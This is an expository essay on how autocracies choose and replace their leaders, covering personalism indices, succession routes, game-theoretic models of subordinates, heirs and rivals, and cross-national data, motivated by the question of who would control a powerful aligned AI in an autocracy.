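# How autocracies choose their leaders, and who would end up controlling aligned AI

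## The routes to supreme power in an autocracy

An autocracy is a state whose rulers did not win power in a reasonably fair and competitive election, or won one and then limited competition in later elections. Autocracies choose their leaders in several ways. Some leaders rise through a ruling party over decades, some inherit the post, some are picked by their predecessor, and some win power in a struggle that ends in prison or death for the losers. Political scientists study these routes mainly to explain why some regimes last and others collapse, but the routes are also relevant to who would control aligned AI. An aligned AI, in the narrow sense, reliably does what the person or body controlling it intends, whether the intention is good or bad. In an autocracy, a powerful system of that kind would probably answer to the supreme leader or to people he appoints. Much would then depend on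 his character, and different routes to power plausibly favour different characters.

### Classifying autocracies

The political scientist Barbara Geddes introduced one of the most widely used classifications in 1999, sorting dictatorships by whether a dominant party, the military as an institution, or a single unconstrained ruler held power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), extended it to 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group can supply leaders and whether that group can restrain them. Iran has been autocratic since 1925, but they count two regimes there: the monarchy of Reza Shah and his son, and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979, ruled first by Khomeini and then by Khamenei. By their figures,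 a regime survives the fall of its dictator about half the time.

They classify a regime by who controls policy, the selection of leaders and the security forces. It is a dominant-party dictatorship if a ruling party does, a monarchy if a royal family does, a military regime if the officer corps does, and a personalist regime if a narrower group around one individual does. Some cases are hybrids, and a few fall into smaller categories such as oligarchy. A regime led by a general is military if other generals can restrain him, but looks personalist if he has jailed or killed fellow officers and runs the secret police himself. (A rival dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland classifies both as military.) According to the think tank CNAS (2021), 23 percent of autocracies were personalist in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010.

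The classification's main weakness is that it gives each regime one label for its whole life. Milan Svolik, another scholar of dictatorship, objected that such categories overlap and leave gaps. He added that "party", "military" and "personalist" each describe a different aspect of politics, so it is hard to say objectively when a party dictatorship has become a personalist one. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review this dispute and treat personalism as a matter of degree. They define it as the extent to which the leader, rather than a party or an army, controls the main levers of power. Every autocracy is personalist to some degree, and that degree can change under the same leader.

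### The personalism index

Geddes, Wright and Frantz later built an index to measure that degree. For each autocracy in each year, researchers answer eight questions about the leader, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda split these into two groups of four. On party and office, the questions are:

- whether access to high office depends on personal loyalty to him;
- whether he created a new support party after taking power;
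- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- whether that committee is absent or a rubber stamp.

On the security forces, they are:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus;
- whether he promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his own group, or forces others to retire;
- whether he has created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself;
- whether he has imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial.

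A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1 using item response theory, a method also used in many standardized exams. The model treats each answer as evidence about a single hidden quantity, here the leader's personal power. In the method's usual form, the chance of a "yes" to question j is 1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))), where θ is the hidden level, bⱼ is the level at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong rulers from weak ones. Unlike a simple count of yeses, this method can give the eight questions different weights.

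Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018), show why a score that changes over time is useful. Many datasets group China, Vietnam and North Korea together because all three have one-party systems and armies that grew out of rebel movements, but their scores differ. China's rose under Mao, steeply during the Cultural Revolution, and fell as the party reasserted itself in the early 1970s and after his death. Vietnam's stayed low for most of the period, and Lê Duẩn's postwar purge of pro-Chinese factions raised it only to the world average. North Korea's rose through the 1950s and 1960s and then stayed high.

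The way researchers assign these scores affects how well they can be used to compare routes to power. Song and Wright's coders look for the first time a leader does something on the list, then leave the answer at "yes" until he leaves office, so the index probably tracks the accumulation of power better than its loss. Their version also has ten questions instead of eight, and one of the new ones asks whether the leader came from his predecessor's family or inner circle. Because that question is about how he got the job, a finding that heirs are "more personalist" on the ten-question score would partly reflect how the score is built.

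Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, replaces the single regime label with separate measures of party dominance, military rule and personalism. He estimates these from dozens of features of dictatorships, and all three can change from year to year. A country can then be described as having both a well-organized party and a dominant leader, which is hard to do when each regime must be assigned one type.

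### Four filters

A filter is any step on the way up that lets some kinds of candidate through more often than others. Who gets through depends on who decides, what they can see, and what they want.

In a ruling party with a working hierarchy, a different set of superiors decides on a candidate's promotion at each level. A small leadership group chooses the top leader, and Geddes and colleagues do not believe that most party members have any influence over that choice. Superiors can see whom a candidate associates with and how he has performed over decades in increasingly senior posts. They want someone able enough to keep the party in power who will also leave them their jobs and their liberty. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator needs allies who invest in the existing institutions instead of plotting against him, but they have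 little reason to do so unless they can trust him not to abuse them. Parties and elections can make his promise not to do so more believable. It seems to follow that promotion through a party favours patient people who expect their turn to come.

Superiors cannot see how the candidate would behave with nobody above him, because he had superiors throughout his record. For example, in 2012 the Chinese Communist Party was looking for a strong and decisive leader to win back a public angry about corruption. *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, an early 2018 article by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright in Good Authority, suggests that the party may have got a stronger man than it had hoped for.

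A term norm, meaning a limit on a leader's years in office or age, creates a vacancy and rules some people out, but it does not choose the successor. Breaches are easy to spot because checking for them requires only dates, but the norm does not test anyone's character. The people with most reason to enforce the limit are those waiting for their turn, and whether they can do so depends on how much power they hold. The central argument of Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* is that rules bind a leader only when they give other members of the elite resources and a following of their own.

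Meng compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single party, a legislature and regular elections. Tanzania's constitution came to include a two-term limit and named the vice president as successor if the president died, and its presidents seldom replaced their vice presidents. The regime has lasted through several presidents. In Guinea, Sékou Touré had no term limit and no clear succession procedure, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession, and it disbanded the party at once. Guinea shows that a regime can have a ruling party that is too weak to control the succession. By Meng's figures, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008, but many of those parties were far too weak to promote or block anyone the leader cared about.

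Succession is institutionalized when known rules or norms govern it and a body other than the leader can enforce them. It is personalist when the incumbent's choice, a family, or an unregulated struggle decides who rules next. Real systems mix the two. Mexican presidents under the Institutional Revolutionary Party followed an institutional rule in serving a single six-year term and never seeking re-election, but each personally picked the next president. An outgoing president who names his successor knows the candidates from years of working with them, and he presumably wants one who will leave him in peace.

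Hereditary succession limits the candidates to one family. Under a fixed rule such as primogeniture, birth order decides, whatever anyone thinks of the heir. Where the rule leaves some choice, the ruler or senior members of the family choose among relatives they have known since childhood, and their main aim is to keep power in the family. If an heir turns out to be a bad ruler, the family can sometimes replace him, though Geddes and colleagues note that royal families seldom arrest or kill the monarchs they replace.

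Dictators who are not monarchs also sometimes hand power to relatives. Song and Wright say this is relatively common in highly personalized autocracies and rare in regimes that already had a party or a rebel army before they took power. North Korea is an unusual case. Its Workers' Party had become a rubber stamp by 1968 and could not stop Kim Il-sung from grooming his son as successor, which he was doing as early as 1974. In China, by contrast, the party congress of 1973 took away Mao's power to name a successor on his own, and after his death members of the Politburo arrested his wife and her allies. Song and Wright think the party's strength when the leader died may help explain why North Korea got a dynasty and China did not.

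In a struggle, many officers, police chiefs and committee members separately decide whom to back, and there is no selector. They can mostly observe only who looks likely to win, and they want to be on the winning side, or at least to survive if they are not. A contender's willingness to strike first may then count for much more than his plans for the country. Meng finds that 44 percent of leadership transitions in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful, so this route is not a marginal one. A purge lets a sitting leader or a winning faction apply the same kind of filter. The leader removes whoever seems dangerous, based on what his informers tell him, and the next leader has to come from those who are left.

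### Route of entry and manner of rule

A leader's route to power does not determine how he rules. Stalin and Xi Jinping both rose through communist parties and then took personal control of them, so "party leader" and "personalist ruler" can describe the same person. When China dropped its presidential term limits in 2018, the Good Authority article assessed Xi against the personalism index. It found that access to high office depended on loyalty to him and that he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus, but that he had no armed force of his own. The article concluded that he was not yet a personalist dictator. More recently, *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) names Xi and Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks and balances.

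Leaders do most of this work after they take power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced the order of the moves for 466 dictators and found that the average score climbs quickly in a leader's first years and slows after about twenty years. In the armed forces, leaders usually start by promoting loyal officers. For 139 dictators that was the only first move, and most made it within a year. Only seven started with a purge alone, and they lasted under four years on average. The 29 who purged as a second step, typically about six years after the first, lasted sixteen. That gap exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because a leader has to survive six years to purge in the sixth, but it does suggest that personal rule rarely begins with a purge. Another 93 dictators made none of the eight moves. Most of them fell quickly, but Leonid Brezhnev, who had risen through the same party as Stalin, led the Soviet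 Union for eighteen years.

### Character, and what evidence can reveal about it

A benign leader would, if unchecked, use power in ways that those affected could broadly accept. A malign leader would, if unchecked, inflict or accept great harm for his own ends or out of cruelty. Many people would fall in between. Both definitions depend on how someone would act without checks, which selectors seldom get to see.

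They look for other traits, which are easy to mistake for good character. Competence is skill at getting things done, and running a province well takes much the same skill as running a system of labour camps well. Competence therefore makes a malign leader worse. A man's loyalty to his superior is little guide to how he treats the people below him, and once he has no superior, he has no one left to be loyal to. Ruthlessness, a readiness to hurt others to get one's way, is closer to malignity, but a man might be merciless towards rivals in the capital and fairly mild towards everyone else. A route could favour any one of these traits without favouring the others.

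A leader's character is also hard to infer from his record. Suppose a president refrains from shooting protesters while his politburo can dismiss him, but shoots them ten years later, after filling it with relatives. His character need not have changed. The difference is a constraint effect, meaning that the same person behaved differently under weaker checks. If two presidents face equally strong politburos and only the one who won office in a struggle shoots protesters, the difference may be a selection effect, meaning that the routes to power picked different people.

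Most comparisons between types of autocracy mix the effect of who rules with the effect of the checks on the ruler. Blattman and colleagues report that growth between 1961 and 2010 averaged 2.31 percent a year in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Their main analysis follows countries as they change from one type to another, which controls for fixed differences between countries. But a change of type can bring in a new ruler along with weaker checks, so a change in growth could come from either or both. The mechanisms they propose mostly concern what rulers can get away with, such as seizing private investments or starting wars whose burdens fall on others.

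If party leaders behave better only because colleagues can remove them, their good record is weak evidence of what they would do with an aligned AI. Parties and armies can check a ruler partly because he needs their members to carry out his orders, and a capable AI might reduce that need. If parties instead pick better people, the advantage might survive the loss of those checks.

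## Formal models of how rulers choose subordinates, heirs and the fate of rivals

Whether a party picks better leaders than a family or an ageing dictator does depends partly on what those choosing stand to gain. Game theorists can analyse these incentives with a formal model. They specify the players, what each of them knows and what each gets from every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Such a model can show which patterns would arise from ordinary self-interest, even if nobody involved were unusually cruel or stupid. It cannot show how often anything happens in real autocracies.

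### Why a ruler might want a mediocre vizier

Many leaders were once subordinates, so a ruler's choice of subordinates affects who can succeed him. His main problem is the loyalty-competence trade-off, the choice between an able subordinate who could betray him effectively and a weaker one who would not betray him. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011).

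Their model has three players: a ruler, an outside enemy who wants to overthrow him, and a vizier, or chief minister. The ruler first decides how competent a vizier to hire. The enemy then tries to win the vizier over. The vizier has imperfect evidence about whether the plot would succeed, and a more competent vizier reads that evidence more accurately. If he stays loyal, he keeps his post for as long as the ruler survives. If he betrays the ruler, he is rewarded if the plot succeeds and punished if it fails. An able vizier is useful because he judges enemies well, but he can use the same skill to judge when it is safe to change sides.

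Suppose, for illustration, that a vizier gains 10 from betraying a weak ruler, loses 15 from betraying a strong one, and gets 0 from staying loyal, and that the ruler is equally likely to be weak or strong. A dull vizier who cannot tell which is the case expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5 from betrayal, so he never betrays. A more perceptive vizier who is just as selfish can tell, and he betrays whenever the ruler is weak, which is half the time.

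Most viziers would fall in between. A vizier who reads the situation correctly with probability q and sees signs of weakness expects 10q − 15(1 − q) from betrayal. This is positive only when q is above 0.6, so the ruler can safely hire a man who is right 55 percent of the time, but not one who is right 70 percent of the time. Harsher punishment does little to deter the best-informed viziers. Raising the penalty for failed treason from 15 to 100 has no effect on a vizier who is always right, because he never joins a plot that fails. The ruler could instead pay him more than 10 to stay loyal, whereas the dull vizier stays loyal without being paid to. Egorov and Sonin add that a dictator cannot credibly promise a failed plotter anything milder than death, and they think this is one reason democracies get more talented people into government.

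The same numbers show why weak rulers tend to choose worse subordinates. Let p be the chance that the ruler is weak. The dull vizier stays loyal as long as p is below 0.6, while the fully informed one betrays with probability p. Suppose also that the able man's work is worth 20 to the ruler and that losing the throne would cost the ruler 100. Hiring the able man then pays only if 20 is more than 100p, so only if p is below 0.2. If the ruler would face a firing squad instead of exile, and losing the throne therefore costs him 200, the limit falls to 0.1. (The pattern breaks down for a ruler who is nearly finished. Once p passes 0.6, the dull vizier betrays too, and hiring him no longer buys any loyalty.)

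Sonin described the result in much the same way in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a column in The Moscow Times. A leader favours loyalty more when his hold on power is shakier and when he worries more about what will happen to him after he leaves office. Sonin's examples included Hitler, who replaced professional commanders with old party comrades late in the war, and Russian election officials who lacked basic statistical skills. He called it a "toy model", meant to give a rough idea of how things work rather than precise forecasts. The Russian example is weak evidence for the model, since a ruler who was just handing out jobs to friends would make similar appointments.

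### Other jobs, and rulers with no vizier

In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able subordinate is dangerous because of what he knows. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) gets a similar result from the subordinate's job prospects if the dictator falls. In each period, the dictator hires someone who is either competent or incompetent at a task such as running the economy. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, his successor may hire people who are out of work.

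In Zakharov's model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, presumably because they have worse prospects under the next dictator and so more to lose from a change of ruler. Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire abler people and fall sooner. Dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often, because they care more about staying in power. A long reign is partly a sign that the ruler chose loyalty over ability, so Zakharov predicts that longer tenures will not go with better economic performance.

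Both models assume that the ruler has a subordinate of some kind. In a model by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the ruler meets a potential agent of random competence and decides whether to appoint him. The threat comes from the agent himself instead of an outside enemy. The game continues after a coup, so a successful agent becomes the ruler and has to decide whom to trust.

They borrow the idea of a relational contract from the economics of organizations. No court could enforce such an understanding, and both sides keep it only because they would lose future benefits by breaking it. In a firm, an employee whose boss breaks the understanding can resign. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, an earlier version of the work, point out that a dictator may treat resignation as betrayal and imprison or kill the subordinate. A coup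 may then be the subordinate's only way out, and it is also the only way to punish a ruler who breaks his word.

The three presented their main results in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a conference session. An able agent produces more for the ruler and is likelier to succeed in a coup. He also has more reason to try one, because he would be better at preventing coups once he was in charge. The ruler has to share enough of the proceeds to keep him content, and this leads to three typical arrangements:

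- An incompetent ruler of a country where holding power is very lucrative tends to rule alone. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man during eight years in power in Uganda and often served as his own defence minister.
- A ruler who does take on an agent usually picks one who is neither very able nor very incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov.
- A very competent ruler can afford a very competent agent. Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his time in power, and İnönü succeeded him as president of Turkey.

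Gehlbach considers the Turkish arrangement an exception, since it also requires the right person to be available at the right time. The cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because it is hard to judge Atatürk's competence without looking at how well his rule went, and the quality of his deputy is part of that. Still, the model usefully predicts that able rulers are more likely to leave able successors, and that the weakest rulers may leave none.

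### Whether to kill a defeated rival

Rulers also have to decide what to do with rivals they have beaten. In *The Killing Game*, Egorov and Sonin model a series of contests for a throne. The winner of each contest either executes the loser or spares him, and a loser who survives challenges again in the next period. Execution therefore gives the winner a period of unchallenged rule. But future rivals will know what he did. A rival who defeats him has good reason to fear being executed if the old ruler regains the throne, and so may not dare to spare him.

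A simplified calculation shows when a winner is better off sparing a defeated rival. Let g be the value to him of the quiet period that killing the rival would bring, p the chance that he later loses, L the extra harm to him of being killed rather than spared after a defeat, and δ the weight he gives to the future, between 0 and 1. Sparing the rival is better when δpL is greater than g. With g = 5, L = 40, δ = 0.8 and p = 0.3, the expected harm from a reputation for killing is 9.6, so he spares the rival. If p is only 0.1, the expected harm is 3.2, so he kills the rival.

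This calculation assumes that later winners will spare a ruler who spared his rivals and kill one who executed them. If they would kill him either way, mercy does not protect him. Rulers can therefore spare their rivals in equilibrium when they expect that they may well lose power one day, they care about their fate afterwards, and each victor treats the loser according to the loser's own record. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, the decision to execute depends on history. Deposed rulers could routinely retire in one country and be killed in another, even if the stakes were the same. The incentive to kill is also much stronger under dynastic rule, plausibly because a deposed king and his sons keep their claim to the throne for life.

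The model does not imply that the most ruthless contender wins. Its players do not differ in how much they like killing, so a ruler who spares his rivals might be kind or only prudent. If contenders did differ in this, either the ruthless or the merciful could be more likely to end up in power. A ruler who kills his rivals gets longer stretches of undisturbed rule but probably won't survive his first defeat, whereas a merciful one may live to compete again. Insecurity gives a ruler a reason to be lenient in this model, but pushes him towards worse subordinates in the vizier model.

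Using a dynamic model, Egorov and Sonin (2023) argue that repression reduces the threats a ruler faces but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence when choosing subordinates. In the vizier example, this is like doubling the ruler's loss if he is overthrown, from 100 to 200. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, until no well-informed subordinate has any chance of stopping a disaster. Their historical examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization.

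In *The Logic of Political Survival*, an influential model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, members of the inner circle support the ruler because they are sure of their place under him and unsure of it under a challenger. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) compares that case with one where they are just as unsure of their place under the present ruler. A surprising corollary is that members can have an incentive to permit purges or destabilize their own ranks, even though they could be purged next. One plausible reason is that a ruler has to give more to keep the support of people who are no safer with him than with a challenger.

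### Heirs as rivals

Naming an heir is an especially dangerous appointment for a ruler. Ambitious people want to be on good terms with the next ruler, so an official heir soon has followers, and he gains from the ruler's early death. But if the ruler names no heir, everyone near the top knows that a struggle is coming, and some may decide to start it early. The political scientist John Herz described this crown-prince problem in a 1952 article on succession in dictatorships, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed it in *Autocracy* (1987).

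Jack Paine's model of power-sharing, from the same American Economic Association session, helps explain why a ruler cannot easily strike a deal with a potential successor. Sharing power helps an opponent defend what the ruler has promised him, but it also helps him attack the ruler. The ruler may therefore prefer to risk a revolt rather than share power. A similar problem seems to apply to heirs. An heir needs troops or allies to be sure that he will inherit, but he may then use them to take power early.

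Tullock thought a son was often the least dangerous choice of heir, partly because a son is young enough to wait. If a ruler of 65 expects to live to 80, a 60-year-old deputy would have to wait until he was 75 to take over. A 35-year-old son would take over at 50 with perhaps decades of rule ahead of him, so he has less to gain from a risky coup. The son's claim also depends largely on his father's standing, so overthrowing his father could weaken that claim.

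Even if a ruler prefers his son as heir, other powerful people still have to accept the son. Tullock argued that they do so to avoid a struggle. Suppose there are three equally strong factions, and in a fight the winner would gain 12 while each loser would lose 9. Each faction has a one in three chance of winning, so it expects ⅓ × 12 − ⅔ × 9 = −2 from fighting. If accepting the son leaves each faction with 2, all three accept him, even if none of them thinks highly of him. A faction with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 7.8 from fighting, so it would fight instead.

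In Tullock's account, hereditary succession is mainly a way for elites to coordinate. They need a candidate whom each expects the others to accept, and a son is the obvious choice. A ruling party with a settled procedure can also provide such a candidate, which is why Jason Brownlee, in his later test of Tullock's argument, looked at whether the party or the ruler came first. The argument also implies that elites hardly screen the heir's character. They need him to be acceptable, and perhaps manageable, but they don't need to believe that he will rule well.

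### Hayek on why bad people rise

None of these models assumes that autocracy attracts worse people than other kinds of government. Hayek (2015) argued that totalitarian government does, in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a reprinted chapter of his 1944 book *The Road to Serfdom*. He was replying to people who thought such a system might be acceptable if decent men ran it. His argument has four main premises, three about a dictator's followers and one about the people who hold office under him.

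Hayek began by claiming that a would-be dictator needs a large group of people with very similar values. He thought that more educated people differ more in their views, so the largest like-minded group would be one with low moral and intellectual standards. He called the point about education only "probably true" and gave no evidence for it. German doctors and lawyers joined the Nazi Party in large numbers, which suggests that education did little to prevent this kind of agreement.

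His second premise was that the dictator enlarges this group by winning over docile and gullible people who will accept any set of values repeated loudly and often enough. The third was that people agree more easily on hatred of an enemy than on any positive task, so a leader who wants mass devotion will give people someone to hate. Both premises are plausible for mass movements and could explain why skilled demagogues do well in a collapsing democracy. They apply much less to a party official who needs the votes of a dozen colleagues, and hardly at all to a crown prince. They also concern what a leader is willing to say and encourage, which is only part of his character.

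The fourth premise matters most here. Many posts in a totalitarian state involve cruelty, deception or spying. Decent people have little reason to want these posts, and those who take them must be willing to do such things, so, in Hayek's words, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power." Hayek cited the economist Frank Knight, who thought the people in charge of such a state were about as likely to dislike power as a tenderhearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

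This is truer when more of the work is cruel and when officials have to do that work to reach the top. Hayek had in mind the Gestapo, the concentration camps and the Propaganda Ministry. An official who spends thirty years running ports and provinces in a milder autocracy has less cruel work to do, although he may still have to jail protesters. The premise also describes the people a dictator wants to carry out his orders, so it applies to the next leader if he was once one of them. Promoted officials and chosen deputies usually were, but the founder of a regime or a king's eldest son may never have been.

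Hayek said a dictator needs subordinates who are wholly committed to him personally and have no principles of their own. These two qualities are in tension, because a man with no principles has no reason to stay loyal once he would gain from betrayal. In the vizier example, such a man betrays the ruler whenever he can see that the ruler is weak. A dictator who fills his government with able and unscrupulous people therefore takes a serious risk, and the vizier models suggest that he would drop the able ones first.

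Separately from his argument about selection, Hayek claimed that a totalitarian dictator would soon have to choose between disregarding ordinary morals and failing at his task. If so, even a decent man would behave badly in the job, and it would matter less how he got it. Hayek accepted that a transition without violence might produce a better type of leader, and that he would rather live under English fascists than any others, but he doubted that the result would be much less intolerable. The argument about the dictator's choice depends on the state pursuing a single overriding goal, as one with a fully planned economy might in wartime, so it is less convincing for a Gulf monarchy that leaves most people's private business alone.

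### Safe colleagues and bad governments that last

A ruling committee has good reason to avoid the kind of person Hayek described, because its members could be among his first victims. This favours candidates who have no personal following in the army or police, who habitually consult others, or who are too old to build up much power. In 1984 the Soviet Politburo chose Konstantin Chernenko, who was 72 and already ill, and he died thirteen months later.

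This gives party selection some protection against obviously ruthless candidates, but an ambitious man has every reason to seem harmless until he has the job. A weak candidate can also become a strong ruler, because the office usually brings influence over appointments. The party may even want a forceful leader, as China's apparently did in 2012, and the restrictions on his power may then disappear, as Egorov and Sonin (2024) note happened there. A candidate who is safe for his colleagues may also be dangerous to everyone else, since a Politburo member who wants to stay out of prison has no particular reason to ask how the candidate treats peasants.

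*Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, models why a bad government may be hard to replace with a better one. In the model, a government is a small group of people whose competence benefits everyone in the society, and who also enjoy the privileges of office. The most competent government always comes to power eventually if incumbents have no special say over changes. But if a change needs the consent of even one incumbent, a less competent government can last forever, and sometimes even the least competent one can.

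An incumbent may block a change that would improve the government because she looks more than one step ahead. Suppose Anna, Boris and Carl form a government, and replacing Carl with the more able Dina would make everyone except Carl better off. Anna would like the change, but she blocks it because she expects that Dina and her allies would then replace Anna with another able person. She would accept Dina if she could be sure of keeping her own seat, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone preferring incompetence.

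Acemoglu and his co-authors use this to compare two kinds of dictatorship. In a "junta-like" one, several members can block a change, and any of them might later lose his place. In a "royalty-like" one, a monarch holds the veto and keeps his position whoever the ministers are. He has less to fear from change, so a monarchy may end up with a more competent government. This advantage depends on how secure he is. A king who thinks his chief minister might depose him faces the same problem as the ruler choosing a vizier.

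### Predictions for each route

The vizier models apply most directly when a ruler designates his successor, since many designated heirs are former subordinates. An insecure ruler should choose someone loyal and mediocre, while a secure and able ruler can risk choosing someone more capable. Because of the crown-prince problem, either ruler will probably also prefer an heir without much of a following, or delay the announcement for as long as he can. The designated successor is therefore someone the ruler himself judged not to be a threat.

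Tullock's argument predicts that sons will succeed their fathers where no faction is confident of winning and no party procedure offers an alternative. If succession follows a fixed birth order, the heir's ability and character should be close to a random draw from the family, apart from the effects of upbringing. A hereditary ruler might tolerate abler ministers than a junta would, but *The Killing Game* suggests that he has more reason to kill deposed relatives and rivals.

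Party promotion probably selects for both competence and loyalty. A provincial boss protected by his superiors has less to fear from an able deputy than a dictator does, so competence may matter more at lower levels and loyalty more near the top. At the very top, colleagues should want a leader who won't threaten them, but they also need a way to hold him to the rules. A model of alternating power by Liu, Luo, Qiu and Yu, from the American Economic Association session, suggests what this requires. In it, the party out of power can withdraw its cooperation if the incumbent never compromises, and that cooperation lasts over the long run only if the two parties take turns in power. The model's example is England's Whigs and Tories, but a norm limiting leaders' terms might work in a similar way.

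The models suggest that power struggles favour people who are good at taking power and willing to betray someone for it. In the vizier example, only the man who can judge when a betrayal will work ever takes part in a successful one. In Gehlbach's model, abler agents are more likely to attempt a coup and to win it. It is less clear that struggles favour killers, because a past killing gives rivals a reason to show no mercy in return. This deters victors from killing unless they already expect to die if they lose.

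None of these models includes what a leader would value once nothing checked him. Their rulers want to survive and enjoy the benefits of office, and their subordinates want pay, promotion and their lives. In the vizier example, the figures of 10 and 15 are the same whether the vizier would go on to abolish torture or expand it. The closest any ruler in the models comes to decency is the merciful victor in *The Killing Game*, who spares his rivals because he may one day lose to one of them. If he were certain never to lose, p would be zero and he would gain nothing by sparing them. What he did would then depend on his character, which the model doesn't include.

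## Cross-national records of how autocrats are replaced

In the formal models, rulers mostly have to fear the people around them, and the historical record broadly supports this. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He left out natural deaths and exits that followed a rule, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

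Svolik counts all 205 removals by insiders as coups, whether or not soldiers took part. The coups therefore include both Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964 and the army's overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Other datasets use other definitions and have quite different totals. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis on coups, one dataset lists about 145 irregular exits of any kind between 1945 and 2015, while another lists 245 removals by coup alone between 1950 and 2024.

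The 68 percent is a share of nonconstitutional exits only. About two-thirds of all dictators in the period left office nonconstitutionally, so insiders removed a little under half of the total. Of 472 leadership transitions in autocracies between 1950 and 2019, 181 (38 percent) were consensual exits by a leader who was still alive. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee 2026), an undergraduate thesis, cites an article by Meng for the claim that over half of transitions between 1946 and 2014 were violent, compared with the 44 percent in Meng's earlier book. The two counts probably use different definitions of transitions or violence.

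### Risk by type of regime and time in office

Geddes and colleagues compared how often leaders lose office in each type of regime, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions. Monarchs have about a 5 percent chance of losing office in any one year. The chance is somewhat higher in dominant-party regimes, and 16 to 20 percent in military regimes. If these risks stayed constant, about 60 percent of monarchs would avoid removal for ten years, compared with only about 14 percent of military rulers at a yearly risk of 18 percent.

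Autocratic regimes fall less often than their leaders do. The yearly risk of regime collapse is about 2 percent for monarchies and 13 percent for military regimes. In personalist dictatorships, the regime is about as likely to fall as the ruler, because the two usually fall together. More than half of all regime breakdowns led to a new autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

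In a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that personal rule makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones end sooner. They also find that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis after the death of a dictator who held great personal power. A party that lets one man dominate it may therefore lose control over who succeeds him.

Coups become much rarer once a leader has been in power for a long time. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers the 181 leaders of non-monarchical autocracies in power at any point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, revolts removed 24 percent and coups removed only 10 percent. Among long-serving personalist rulers, 40 percent died in office, as did half of those aged 65 or over. These older personalist rulers stayed in power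 for 36 years on average.

Svolik argues that a new dictator usually depends on allies who can threaten to remove him. If he takes some of their power and they fail to react in time, he becomes harder to remove, which makes it easier to take more. Eventually they can no longer threaten him. Svolik expects this to be rare, because the allies have a strong reason to stop it early, but thinks it can happen in any kind of dictatorship. He gives Stalin after the purges and Mao after 1958 as examples.

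Part of the difference between new and long-serving rulers is survivorship bias, since coups remove many weak leaders before they reach twenty years in power. Coups may also have become less common after the Cold War. Still, the rulers who last longest tend to be those whose colleagues can no longer dismiss them, however they took office.

### Life after office

Geddes and colleagues looked at what happened to leaders immediately after their removal. In personalist dictatorships, 69 percent ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party dictatorships. The rates for monarchs and military rulers were in between.

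It also matters who takes over. If the regime survives, the former leader's fate is mostly in the hands of his old allies, but if it falls, his enemies decide. For leaders who fell along with their regimes, these were the chances of avoiding all three punishments:

| Type of regime that fell | If a new autocracy followed | If a democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
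| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Geddes and colleagues suggest that a well-developed party or a professional army can survive a change of regime and protect its former leader, or hold the new government to a promise of immunity. Personalist rulers usually have neither kind of organization. The gap is probably also partly due to the fact that personalist rulers seldom leave office in a regular manner. Only about 8 percent of leaders who left that way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly.

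These risks give personalist rulers a strong reason to stay. Military governments facing an economic crisis or active popular opposition often negotiate a return to the barracks, where the officers still have careers. Personalist dictators rarely negotiate their departure. Geddes and colleagues think an outside mediator would probably have to offer them safe exile, and they may still refuse to leave. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi ignored repeated appeals from neighbouring and Western governments to step down and seek asylum, and Libyan rebels killed him later that year.

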